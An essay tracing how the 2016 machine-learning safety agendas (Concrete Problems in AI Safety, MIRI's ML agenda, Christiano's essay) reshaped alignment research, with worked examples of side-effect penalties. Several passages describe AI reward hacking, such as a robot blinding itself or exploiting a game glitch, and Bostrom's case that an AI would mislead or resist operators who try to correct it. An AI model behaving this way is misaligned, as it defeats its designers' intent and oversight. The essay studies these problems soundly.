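# How the 2016 machine-learning safety agendas changed what counts as alignment research

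## Alignment research before 2016 and the three documents of that year

AI alignment is research on building AI systems that pursue what people intend them to pursue. In 2014, much of the technical work under that name was mathematics about idealised reasoning agents and had limited connection to the work of engineers training neural networks. Three documents from 2016 made the connection closer. In June, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) set out five research problems about unintended harm from machine-learning systems. In July, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, published *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky et al., 2016), which set out eight problems about much more capable machine-learning systems. In November, Paul Christiano, who had co-written the June paper, published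 the essay "Prosaic AI alignment", urging researchers to plan for human-level AI built without any new insight into how intelligence works.

### How a machine-learning system gets its behaviour

Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a program learns its behaviour from data or trial and error, rather than following rules written by a programmer. For example, nobody can write a workable rule for recognising cats from pixels, so engineers gather thousands of photographs, have people label each one "cat" or "no cat", and feed them to a neural network, which is in effect a very long formula with many adjustable numbers. The training program runs a photograph through the formula, compares the answer with the label, and slightly adjusts each number in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this until the errors stop shrinking. In this method, called supervised learning,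 the labels supply the right answers. The network usually does well on new photographs if they resemble the ones it was trained on.

The quantity that training pushes up or down is the objective function. In Conn's *Transcript* (2016), the record of a podcast interview, Dario Amodei gives some everyday cases. For a speech recogniser the objective is the share of words it gets right, for an image classifier the share of images it puts in the correct class, and for a Go program the probability of winning. (In practice engineers often substitute a smoother quantity that is easier to improve in small steps.)

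Reinforcement learning (RL) does without right answers. The system tries actions, a number called the reward follows each one, and training makes the actions that led to more reward likelier. Picture a corridor of five squares with a piece on the middle square, and a program that can move the piece left or right. Reaching the right-hand end earns a reward of 1 and finishes the run; every other move earns 0. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards after the first, second and third moves, the usual objective is the average, over many runs, of

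r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a run of right, right scores 0.9, and a run of right, left, right, right scores 0.9³, or about 0.73. The program begins by moving at random. When a run ends in reward, training raises the probability of the moves in it, and raises it more for the run with the higher score. After enough runs the piece goes straight to the right.

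Anything the designer leaves out of the reward does not affect this process. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a learner rewarded for its score in a video game. If the game has a glitch that yields enormous scores, a learner that finds the glitch will exploit it and ignore the parts of the game that the programmers cared about. A more capable learner is more likely to find the glitch. Better learning can therefore produce worse results by the designer's own standards, and that possibility connects ordinary machine learning with the larger fears about AI that were circulating by 2014.

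### *Superintelligence* and MIRI's 2014 agenda

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, gave those fears their best-known form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, named for a system smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. The argument is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a system that is very good at reaching its goal will tend to acquire resources, including those that people are using. It will also have a reason to mislead or resist operators who try to give it a different goal, because its present goal would then go unmet. None of this requires malice or a lust for power. The argument, if it is sound, applies to systems of every design, not just neural networks. This generality made it hard to turn into experiments, because people working with neural networks had nothing specific to try.

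Soares and Fallenstein (2014) turned this worry into a research programme in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a title MIRI gave the agenda only in 2016. They call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals and does not merely seem to. One of their cautionary examples is an experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by variation and selection, to design an oscillator. The algorithm turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. It would not have found that solution in a simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that when a system is far cleverer than this one and its failure could be catastrophic, its designers need a formal account of why it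 should behave well outside tests, as well as evidence that it behaves well in them.

MIRI wanted an idealised account of general intelligence, and its model was computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised solution, which was to search the whole tree of possible moves and replies. No real computer can finish that search, but Shannon's description let programmers understand what their shortcuts were approximating. The kind of work MIRI proposed is now called "agent foundations", the mathematical study of how an ideal or highly reliable agent would believe, decide and represent itself.

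The agenda covers six topics, four of them about making an agent reliable at pursuing any goal at all:

- Realistic world-models: how can an agent learn about, and have goals about, a world that physically contains the agent, when the standard theory puts the agent outside its environment?
- Decision theory: what makes an action the best one available, for instance in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself, where standard causal reasoning recommends betrayal even though both copies are bound to choose alike?
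- Logical uncertainty: how should a reasoner assign probabilities to consequences it has no time to work out, like a person who knows every part of a Rube Goldberg machine and still cannot say where the ball will come out?
- Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge: how can an agent have justified trust in a successor that is smarter than itself, and whose choices it therefore cannot compute in advance?
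- Error tolerance: how can designers build a system that lets people correct it or shut it down, and that has no incentive either to prevent the pressing of the off button or to bring it about?
- Value learning: how can a system learn from examples what its operators want, given that nobody can write all of it down, and how can it notice what the examples leave open?

A researcher could make progress on the first four with pencil and paper, and MIRI's researchers largely did.

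Soares and Fallenstein also state four criteria for choosing their problems. A problem had to be tractable, meaning concrete enough for immediate progress. It had to be uncrowded, so they leave out program verification, the mathematical checking of software, which they think is crucial but which an active community was already working on. It had to concern aligned systems in particular rather than intelligent systems in general. And it had to be work that people could not safely hand over to the AI systems that would come before the dangerous one. Computer vision fails this last condition because a capable automated engineer could improve it even if the engineer's own vision was poor at first. Error tolerance meets the condition because a system with an incentive to deceive its makers could not be trusted to design a way to remove that incentive.

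The demand for focus is in slight tension with the list, since Soares and Fallenstein concede that decision theory and logical uncertainty strike some readers as general AI theory, and that progress on them might help people build intelligent systems of any kind. They reply that engineers may well reach powerful AI without this theory, by accumulating heuristics that happen to work, but are unlikely to reach aligned AI that way. This is a bet about what could justify trusting a machine, and readers who think experiments on intermediate systems can provide much of that justification will find the list far less compelling.

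They started in 2014 even though they accepted that most of the work of aligning real systems could not begin until somebody had a working design. They chose questions that almost any sufficiently advanced system would raise, whether it arrived in ten years or in a hundred. Theory has often come before application, but sometimes application has come first, and they did not want to leave the order to chance in this case. They acknowledged that early work might prove irrelevant, but thought the risk of making no preparations was substantially larger.

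### What had changed by early 2016

Within about a year and a half, there was at least a candidate for what an advanced system might look like. Researchers at DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, had combined RL with deep neural networks (networks with many layers) to produce programs that learned to play a wide variety of Atari video games well. Go had long been a standard example of a game that computers could not play well, but in March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world. AlphaGo's networks had learned partly from records of human games, which is supervised learning, and partly by RL. The program combined these networks with a search through many possible continuations of the game.

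Mainstream opinion had also shifted somewhat. In 2015 an open letter called for research on how to reap the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls. Amodei and colleagues put the number of signatories at 8,600, many of them AI researchers. An accompanying paper by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark set out research priorities, covering near-term and long-term questions, some of them outside computer science. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the letter, also awarded research grants, one of which supported Christiano's work on *Concrete Problems*.

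Many machine-learning researchers still dismissed concerns about AI's long-term risks. Conn watched four White House symposia on AI in the summer of 2016 and noticed that speakers often insisted only short-term issues deserved discussion, then brought up control and transparency when describing their own research. Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, had compared worrying about the long-term problems of AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

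Amodei had worked at Baidu and then at Google. He told Conn's listeners that he came to the subject because systems he had built were brittle. A speech recogniser trained on clear, unaccented American speech did very well on similar speech but terribly on accents or background noise. He found Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known writer, thought-provoking, but he held that machine-learning researchers should, for now, stick to the kinds of scenario that existing systems present. The literature on such failures was scattered, and much of it was tied to particular applications and older than the recent advances. He wanted to pull it together and work in what he called a "middle space" between it and the visionaries.

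### Four dates and one recurring name

MIRI moved first, announcing on 4 May 2016 that half its research team, Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, would spend most of their time for at least the next year on a new programme about machine learning. Taylor wrote in the announcement that recent progress suggested fairly simple methods inspired by neural networks could be very powerful and general, so it made sense to ask what would follow if techniques like those of the day led to AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with human-level ability across most domains). She also argued that the new work lent itself better to collaboration because it had more obvious connections to mainstream machine learning than MIRI's recent results in logical uncertainty or game theory.

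*Concrete Problems* came out on 21 June. Amodei and Chris Olah, both at the research group Google Brain, were joint first authors. Their co-authors were Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Christiano of UC Berkeley, John Schulman of the new laboratory OpenAI, and Dan Mané of Google Brain. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), a notice published the same day, credits the Google Brain researchers with leading the work. The paper is about "accidents", roughly the unintended harm caused by badly designed learning systems. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called most of the earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" and wanted to ground it in real machine-learning research. His description is fair to Bostrom's scenarios but less fair to the 2014 agenda, whose problems are stated precisely enough but concern mathematical objects that nobody was building.

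On 27 July MIRI published the full version of the programme it had announced in May. Taylor, Yudkowsky, LaVictoire and Critch wrote it. In the accompanying post, *New paper*, MIRI said it would split its time about equally between the new agenda and the old one.

Christiano's essay followed on 19 November, while he was still a graduate student. Filan (2021), who interviewed him, reports that he finished a PhD in learning theory in 2017 and went on to alignment research at OpenAI. He had already worked on logical uncertainty, a topic in agent foundations, and Soares and Fallenstein cite that work. He also co-wrote the June paper. Taylor and colleagues say that conversations with him inspired some of their topics, and they thank him for seeding many of their initial ideas, with particular influence on two of the eight problems.

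The circle around him was small. Amodei and colleagues thank Taylor for helpful discussions, and MIRI's May announcement thanks Olah, Amodei and Steinhardt. Karnofsky (2016), in a post also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, welcomed the June paper on behalf of the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of work on AI risk, and disclosed that four of the paper's authors were friends and technical advisors of the organisation. Agreement among the three documents is therefore weak evidence that separate groups reached the same view independently.

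In July 2016, MIRI wrote that its agent foundations agenda starts from the long-term problems that people understand least, while *Concrete Problems* starts from those that apply best to present systems, since they are the easiest to connect with what AI researchers already do. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein had treated an active research community around a problem as a reason to leave it alone, whereas Amodei and colleagues, in *Concrete Problems*, saw such a community as a reason to start there.

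For a while, researchers seemed to have no need to choose among these agendas. Mallah's (2017) survey of safety research for the Future of Life Institute, last edited on 2 January 2017, borrowed heavily from the 2014 agenda, the 2015 priorities, *Concrete Problems* and MIRI's machine-learning agenda. A survey can include all of them, but researchers have limited time and funders have limited money. What came to count as alignment research after 2016 that had not counted before, and what lost its standing?

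## Safety problems defined as accidents in machine-learning systems

Amodei and colleagues studied one class of the harms AI might do, which they called accidents and defined as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design of real-world ...". For example, it would be an accident if an office-cleaning robot knocked over a vase because the quickest way across the room ran through it. The robot's engineer wanted the vase whole, nobody tampered with the robot, and the harm came from the design.

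The same paper contains two other wordings that do not quite match. In the introduction, Amodei and colleagues tie accidents to machine learning in particular, saying they can happen when somebody specifies the wrong objective function, takes too little care over the learning process, or makes some other machine-learning implementation error. A page later they describe a designer with a task in mind and a system that produces "harmful and unexpected results". But harm can be unintended without being unexpected. A company that knows its robot breaks about one vase a week does not intend the breakages but does expect them. They count as accidents under the first wording but arguably not under the second. This difference matters a good deal in the real cases below.

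Amodei and colleagues list other concerns separately: privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency, and policy on economic and social effects. The office robot roughly illustrates how some of these differ. If a thief gets past the robot by fooling its camera, that is a security problem, because an adversary is attacking a legitimate system. If the thief builds his own robot to search the desks, that is abuse, which later writers usually call misuse. If the company keeps the robot's video of everybody's papers, the problem is privacy. If the robot works perfectly and the cleaners lose their jobs, the harm is economic.

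Fairness problems are harder to separate from accidents. In the interview that Conn recorded in August 2016, Amodei told Seth Baum, who ran a think tank called the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, about Google's photo software, which had labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. Amodei gave this as an example of a machine-learning failure and blamed training data made up largely of white faces. The error fits every definition of an accident in the paper, and it is also a clear case of a system treating one group worse than another. Amodei and colleagues allow for such overlap, so their list is best read as a way of dividing up the work.

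### Where in the design things went wrong

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" derives its five problems by sorting accidents according to where in the design process the fault lies. If a system would still do harm after learning perfectly from unlimited data, the designer has given it the wrong objective. In other cases, the designer can tell good behaviour from bad but cannot practically check it often, so the system has to extrapolate from the few cases that were checked. In the remaining cases, the objective is right and the system would behave well if it understood its surroundings, but its data are poor or its model is too crude. Amodei compared this last kind of fault to a child who has never touched a stove and who may be learning in a perfectly sensible way but still burn someone.

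Amodei and colleagues illustrate each problem with the cleaning robot:

- Side effects (wrong objective): the robot knocks over the vase because going round it would take longer.
- Reward hacking (wrong objective): the robot gets its reward when it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- Scalable oversight (objective too costly to check): the robot should throw away stray sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, without asking everyone in the building about every object.
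- Safe exploration (faulty learning): while trying out ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop into an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift (faulty learning): a robot trained on factory floors uses the same harsh chemicals in an office.

The rule is useful because it helps an engineer decide what to change. More training data will not protect the vase if the objective gives it no value, and a better objective will not help a robot that has never encountered a socket. But one failure can have several causes, so the rule does not always give a single answer. Amodei treated the photo labels as distributional shift, since the faces were unlike those in the software's training data. An objective that counts every wrong label equally is also at fault, because it ignores the fact that some are grossly insulting. Amodei partly made this point when he said the network did not know the label was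 offensive.

Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, restated the rule so that two of its categories both involve extrapolation. She described the oversight problem as extrapolation from limited information about the objective, and the learning problems as extrapolation from limited training data or with an inadequate model. She called the list comprehensive but probably not exhaustive.

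### The case for leaving out extreme scenarios

Olah wrote in the launch post that the purpose was to start developing practical ways of engineering AI systems that work safely and reliably. He also described the five problems as "minor issues today" that would matter for future systems. The case for approaching future risk through minor present issues has four premises:

1. People can discuss accidents productively without extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent agent with the wrong objective.
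2. Bringing in extreme scenarios can lead to speculation that lacks precision.
3. General causes lie behind individual failures, so researchers can study the causes instead of patching one failure at a time.
4. Work on those causes helps with present systems and with much more powerful ones.

The cleaning robot example does much to show that extreme scenarios are unnecessary. Anyone can see what is wrong with a robot that disables its own vision, and the example does not depend on superhuman intelligence. Amodei told Baum that even Oren Etzioni, a prominent critic of long-term worries about AI, had praised the paper in the press. But Amodei and colleagues still relied on hypothetical scenarios. The robot is fictional, and Amodei called one of its predicaments a parable. If the problems were minor in 2016, the case for building a research programme around them had to rest on a forecast that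 they would become more serious.

The forecast rests on three trends. The first is the growing promise of RL, where a system's actions change the situation it faces next. Some of the five problems make sense only in that setting, and others get harder there. Amodei mentioned to Baum that Google had just announced an RL system controlling power in its data centres. The second trend is towards more complex agents and environments. A busy office has more things to break than a simple simulation, and a system may need to be quite sophisticated before it can cheat its reward in a dangerous way, which may be why so few people had studied these problems. The third trend is towards autonomy. When a speech recogniser makes a mistake, a person usually reads the output before anything happens, but a machine running an industrial process may do damage that nobody can correct.

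Amodei and colleagues say these trends may amplify safety problems, but accept that such problems can exist without them. That concession matters most for autonomy. They say that systems which only make recommendations typically have limited potential for harm. But a recommendation that people have stopped checking is close to a decision, as in their own distributional shift example of a classifier that gives a wrong diagnosis so confidently that no doctor looks at the case.

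Amodei and colleagues claim only that extreme scenarios can lead to speculation, and they cite two critics of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. This seems right about how the audience of 2016 reacted. Amodei thought the vagueness of long-term risk bothered people like Etzioni because they could not see how to work on it. The claim is weaker as a criticism of the scenarios themselves, because the problems in MIRI's 2014 agenda were precise even though nobody had a system to test answers on. Amodei gave Baum a better argument, the "empirical feedback loop", in which a researcher predicts that a system has some fault, runs the test, finds only part of the fault, and tries again. That is a reason to prefer working on present systems even if discussion of future ones is perfectly precise.

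*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also had a purpose that it does not state. In *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation among the founders of the AI company Anthropic, who include Amodei and Olah, one founder who had worked on the paper calls it "almost a kind of political project". He recalls that many people did not take safety seriously then, so the aim was to collect problems that researchers would accept as reasonable and to find credible authors at several institutions. He talked to 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing. He was speaking years later, but his account is more credible because it hardly flatters the paper, whose problems he says are "not really the right problems". The paper's premises may still be true, but its problems were chosen partly because sceptical colleagues would accept them, and not only for their importance.

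Treating accidents as a research field, rather than a list of bugs, assumes that they have general causes. A designer can penalise a robot for breaking a vase, but would then need separate penalties for damaging the sockets, the walls and everything else in the room. Amodei and colleagues point out that painting, cleaning and factory robots should all avoid knocking into furniture, so a solution found for one might carry over to the others. They also admit that engineers had handled many existing problems with ad hoc fixes, so the assumption is partly a prediction that such fixes will stop being enough as systems become more autonomous. In 2016 the evidence for general causes was that different failures could be described in similar ways, and only experiments could settle whether similar remedies would work.

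Amodei told Baum that if an AI system more powerful than humans had the problems in the paper, the result would be something like the scenarios Bostrom describes. Krakovna also thought the problems were relevant to both near and distant risks. But even if a cleaning robot and a superintelligence could fail for the same reason, the same solution might not work for both. Bolting a cover over the camera switch stops a cleaning robot from blinding itself, but it does nothing about a system that can talk a technician into removing the cover. Amodei said only that he hoped the present work would start to shed light on the longer-term issues. The paper makes a stronger claim, calling its approach "likely to be robustly useful" across short-term and long-term risks. It was reasonable to hope that the same work would help with both, but nobody had shown in 2016 that it would.

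### The "futurist community"

Near the end of their paper, Amodei and colleagues describe other groups working on AI safety. One consists of engineers who study systems that interact with the physical world, and who had formally verified the United States' aircraft collision avoidance system. Another is the "Futurist Community", academics and non-profits concerned about superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues name two members, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed. They say that MIRI had studied some of the same issues "at a more philosophical level". Their reservation about both communities is that neither had focused much on modern machine learning.

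This description changed what counted as work in the field. In 2014, MIRI and FHI were near the centre of technical work on the risks of very advanced AI. Under the new description, machine-learning research was at the centre, and the organisations that had warned about these risks were one of several neighbouring communities. Work qualified if researchers could run experiments on it with current methods, which excluded proofs about idealised agents, however much they might eventually matter.

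The label was not quite fair to the neighbouring researchers whose work the paper drew on. Amodei and colleagues say that reward hacking generalises "wireheading", an older term for a system seizing control of its own reward signal, and they credit earlier informal work on "low impact agents" by Stuart Armstrong of FHI. Armstrong had also just co-written a paper with Laurent Orseau of DeepMind about interrupting RL agents safely, and Krakovna presents the Google Brain agenda as following soon after that work. So at least one of the futurists was already doing machine-learning theory with a leading laboratory.

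Nobody seems to have taken offence. MIRI's newsletter that summer called the paper "a very promising new AI safety research agenda". Amodei told Baum he was glad someone was thinking about the extreme scenarios and described his difference with such people as "tactical". But even a tactical difference can determine what counts as part of a field if most newcomers learn the subject from one side.

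### Accidents with causes outside the model

Other critics thought the new scope still focused too narrowly on the machine. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) took three of the five problems, found a real case that seemed to fit each definition, and examined what had actually gone wrong.

Raji and Dobbe use self-driving cars as their example for safe exploration, since companies test them on public roads partly to collect training data. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Early reporting blamed the software for failing to identify a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. They report that the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated, instead named Uber's "inadequate safety culture" as the cause. The test driver had been looking at a phone throughout the trip, and Uber's managers rarely reviewed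 drivers' behaviour afterwards, although they had the means to do so.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, trace the causes of the same death further back. On their account, the car detected the woman early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe conclude that discussions of accidents and misuse tend to focus on the last step in the causal chain, when a system fails or a person abuses it. They argue for also considering "structure", meaning the incentives and competition that make risky choices attractive.

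The other crash Raji and Dobbe discuss happened in May 2016 near Williston, Florida, where a Tesla on autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system at any time. Raji and Dobbe report that the NTSB stressed his overreliance on the automation and Tesla's ineffective way of checking that he was paying attention. Researchers had been designing this kind of override for RL agents. In the Tesla, the override worked as built but didn't help because the driver wasn't ready to use it.

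Raji and Dobbe's example of side effects is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's recommendations that led to a lawsuit over the exposure of subscribers' private records. In the vase story, a well-meaning designer forgets something, whereas Netflix stood to gain from better recommendations while its subscribers bore the risk. The subscribers could sue only because American law gives unusual protection to records of what people watch. Raji and Dobbe also add harms that occur before a system acts, such as the treatment of badly paid workers who label graphic material for training.

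Raji and Dobbe illustrate scalable oversight with a medical example. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on an adviser built with IBM's Watson. Privacy law kept patient records out of reach, so the system learned from guidelines and journal articles as a proxy for experience with patients. Raji and Dobbe report that in 2018 a new drug changed the guidelines for lung cancer after a trial with 55 patients, only four of whom had that disease, and that Watson would not change its predictions based on four cases. They present the project's closure as a result of this, which cannot be quite right, since an article they cite on MD Anderson's break with Watson dates from 2017. The error does not undermine their more general point that some tasks suit machine learning and others do not. They note that Watson did better with genetic data, which are structured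 and consistent. Sorting tasks this way helps a designer improve a system, but it does not address whether to build the system.

Raji and Dobbe chose a handful of cases to fit the definitions, so these cases cannot show how often institutions rather than models are to blame. The two crashes are still strong evidence because official investigators judged what caused them.

Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, also objects to the word "accident". He argues that it makes a disaster sound unforeseeable and so excuses people who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests a villain. He expects the real danger to come from people who knowingly accept some risk to everyone for a large benefit to themselves. Elsewhere, Krueger borrows a scale from law that runs from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence down to true accidents,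 which nobody could have been expected to foresee. The 2016 paper's definition of accidents covers far more than this last category, because "poor design" plainly includes negligence. Amodei and colleagues did not excuse anybody, but they classify accidents by which part of the design failed and not by who knew about it, so their classification leaves out the fact that the engineers who switched off Uber's brake knew.

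The argument continued in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025), which responded to the International AI Safety Report. That report, a survey by 96 experts, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It classes both bias and loss of control as malfunctions, although the 2016 paper had listed fairness as a separate concern. Dobbe objects to calling harm from a foreseeable malfunction "unintended". He also argues that safety is a property of the whole system, including its operators and the organisation around them, so nobody can establish it by examining a model alone.

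The best reply is that Amodei and colleagues chose one class of harm and said so. They cited some work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, and wrote that they strongly supported such work and expected it to overlap fruitfully with their own. Amodei told Baum that research is a process of specialisation and that he was interested in fairness and economic effects. Leaving out harms that a paper never claimed to cover is not a defect, and this completely answers the Netflix case and the case of the data workers.

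The crashes are harder to fit into the paper's categories. They were unintended deaths involving real AI systems, which is the paper's stated subject. But in the Tempe crash, engineers had turned off a brake to impress an executive, which is not a wrong objective, an objective that is hard to evaluate, or a fault in learning. A defender could cite the narrower wording in the introduction, which limits accidents to errors related to machine learning. That makes the paper consistent, but it also makes "accident" mean a failure that machine-learning researchers could have prevented, and on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account, the Tempe crash was not such a failure.

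## Wrong objectives: side effects and reward hacking

A robot with the wrong objective may do its job but damage something along the way, or it may earn a high score without doing the job. Amodei and colleagues call the first problem a side effect and the second reward hacking. In 2016, most illustrations of either problem involved imaginary robots or simple games. By 2026, reward hacking was making measurements of a leading commercial model unreliable, while researchers had tested penalties for side effects mostly in small simulated worlds.

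### Why a narrow objective makes damage cheap

Suppose a designer wants a robot to carry a box across a room, and a vase stands in the shortest path. The robot earns 10 points for delivering the box and loses 0.1 for each step. The direct route takes six steps and scores 9.4, while the route around the vase takes eight and scores 9.2, so the robot gains 0.2 by walking through the vase.

This objective gives the same score whether the vase is whole or broken, as long as the box arrives after the same number of steps. Training would therefore favour a direct route that breaks the vase, even if the vase were priceless and the route saved only a thousandth of a point. Stuart Russell has made the point more generally, in a passage that Taylor and colleagues quote. If an objective depends on only some of the variables in a problem, a system optimising it will often push the others to extreme values,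 and people may care a great deal about one of those.

A penalty of more than 0.2 for breaking the vase would fix this case, but nobody can set a penalty for every breakable object in advance. Amodei and colleagues therefore looked for a single penalty on changing the environment. They expected it to help because people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so an arbitrary change is more likely to do harm than good. This assumption is reasonable for an office but not for a burning building. They also accept that change is only a proxy for harm to other people's interests, since an agent doesn't need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes.

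### Penalties on change and on influence

A penalty of this kind turns the objective into

score = task reward − β × amount of change

where β sets how heavily change counts. If a broken vase is one unit of change, any β above 0.2 sends the robot round it. There is an upper limit too, because the box has also moved. If that counts as another unit, then with β above 9.2 the robot does best by never setting off. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use the example of an omelette, which nobody can make without breaking eggs. The reward for the omelette should outweigh the penalty for the eggs, but the reward for a slightly quicker walk should not outweigh the penalty for the vase. If a task needs a great deal of change and the tempting damage counts as very little, no value of β will achieve both.

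Measuring change is harder. The simplest measure is the distance between the environment's present state and its starting state, which Amodei and colleagues write as d(s_i, s_0). Setting β = 0.5 is enough to protect the vase. But if an office worker takes a folder off a shelf, the missing folder also counts as one unit of change, and the robot loses 0.5. Standing in her way takes two extra steps, for a penalty of only 0.2, so the robot gains 0.3 by obstructing her. Raising β to protect the vase better makes the robot willing to accept a larger penalty to stop her. The robot would also resist every other source of change, including natural ones.

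A better comparison is with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Amodei and colleagues use π_null for a very passive policy, such as standing still. The worker takes her folder whether or not the robot acts, so the robot is no longer penalized for her action. But standing still can cause harm, since a robot that suddenly stops acting while it holds a heavy box may drop it. So Amodei and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that people know to be safe, even if it is clumsy, and improving on that.

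Both comparisons also depend on how the designer describes the world. A spinning fan counts as constantly changing if the description includes the position of each blade, but not if it includes only whether the fan is on.

The designer could also have the system learn the penalty. Since robots with different jobs should avoid much of the same damage, training on many tasks might produce a separate component for side effects that engineers could move to a new robot. Amodei and colleagues offer no counterexample to this proposal, but the component would probably cover only the kinds of damage in its training tasks. A penalty learned among tables and chairs, for example, may be no use in a room full of electronics.

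The last kind of penalty in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" applies to influence, meaning what the robot could do. It is meant to discourage a cleaning robot from carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if the robot has no plan to use the water there. One measure of influence is empowerment, the largest possible mutual information between an agent's potential future actions and its potential future state. Mutual information is the amount, in bits, that knowing one thing reveals about another. An agent in a locked room has low empowerment because its choices make little difference to where it ends up. Its empowerment would rise if it had the key.

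Empowerment fails because it measures how precisely an agent controls its surroundings, which can differ greatly from how much the agent affects them. An agent that can press a button to cut the power to a million houses gets only one bit of empowerment from it, because the only choice is whether to press. An agent that can make 16 different gestures while somebody writes each one down gets four bits, because the notes record exactly which gesture it made, although the gestures affect nothing else. A penalty on empowerment would therefore be larger for the gestures than for the button. It could also reward the agent for smashing a vase, because the agent would then lose the option of smashing it later.

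### MIRI's impact measures

MIRI's machine-learning agenda covers the same problem under the heading "impact measures". Taylor and colleagues cite the methods in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and remark that each has significant drawbacks, which "Concrete Problems" had already described. Their example is a system that builds a house for a homeless family. The system should avoid large unwanted effects, such as stripping the neighbours' houses for materials, while still having the large and wanted effect of changing the family's life.

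This example shows a problem with using a passive policy as the baseline. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein had proposed summarising the world in a few key features and measuring how much the system's plan changes them compared with doing nothing. By that measure, a family living in its new house for years counts as a large impact, so the system might get a better score by building the house and then keeping the family out.

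Taylor and colleagues suggest using causation to separate intended effects from unintended ones. An effect is probably intended if it follows from achieving the goal, and probably unintended if the system causes it some other way. The family's better life follows from having the house, whereas the neighbours' loss comes from how the system got its bricks. They admit that this test is imperfect, since a badly designed house might collapse, and that unintended effect would also follow from building it. The system would therefore still have to ask people about some effects.

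The two 2016 agendas addressed the same problem but set different standards for a solution. Amodei and colleagues thought that a good side-effect penalty would supplement testing and careful design. Taylor and colleagues wanted methods that would keep working on systems much more capable than any that existed, which rules out a penalty that such a system could satisfy through a loophole.

### Side-effect penalties in small worlds

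Amodei and colleagues had proposed a first experiment in which an agent moves a block through a room full of vases, with a new layout for each run. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) soon introduced a similar test as part of a set of tiny environments, none larger than ten squares by ten. Each environment has a reward function, which the agent receives, and a hidden performance function, which measures what the designers wanted. In the side-effects environment, a box blocks the way to the goal. The short route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently, while a slightly longer route leaves it where the agent can still move it back. The reward function counts only time and reaching the goal, but the performance function deducts 10 points for a box in a corner.

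Leike and colleagues trained two standard deep RL agents for a million steps, and both learned to push the box into the corner. As they note, this was unsurprising because neither agent could detect the hidden deduction. The result is therefore weak evidence about the danger of RL agents. The environments were more useful as an easy way to test proposed remedies.

Krakovna and colleagues used such environments to take the penalty apart. They separated the choice of baseline (the state to compare with) from the choice of deviation measure (how to compare). One obvious measure asks only whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. It gives the maximum penalty to any irreversible act, so breaking one vase costs the same as breaking a hundred. Their alternative, relative reachability, considers every possible state and averages the loss in the agent's ability to reach it:

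d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

where R(x; s) is 1 if the agent can certainly get from x to s, and less if it may fail or, in one version, if the journey is long. Imagine a world of 20 states, all within reach at the baseline. Pushing the box sideways puts two of them out of reach for good, for a penalty of 0.1. Pushing it into the corner puts ten out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. The cruder measure gives 1 in both cases because the agent can't restore the exact baseline either way.

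They also built a conveyor-belt sushi bar to test the objection that an agent might resist changes made by other people. A dish moves along the belt towards a hungry customer, and the agent can reach its goal just as quickly whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. On a scale from 0 (interference) to 1 (the best behaviour), an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. An agent with a relative reachability penalty measured from the starting state took the customer's food and scored 0. This result is more damaging than the failure of the standard agents in 2017, because the safety measure itself caused the bad behaviour.

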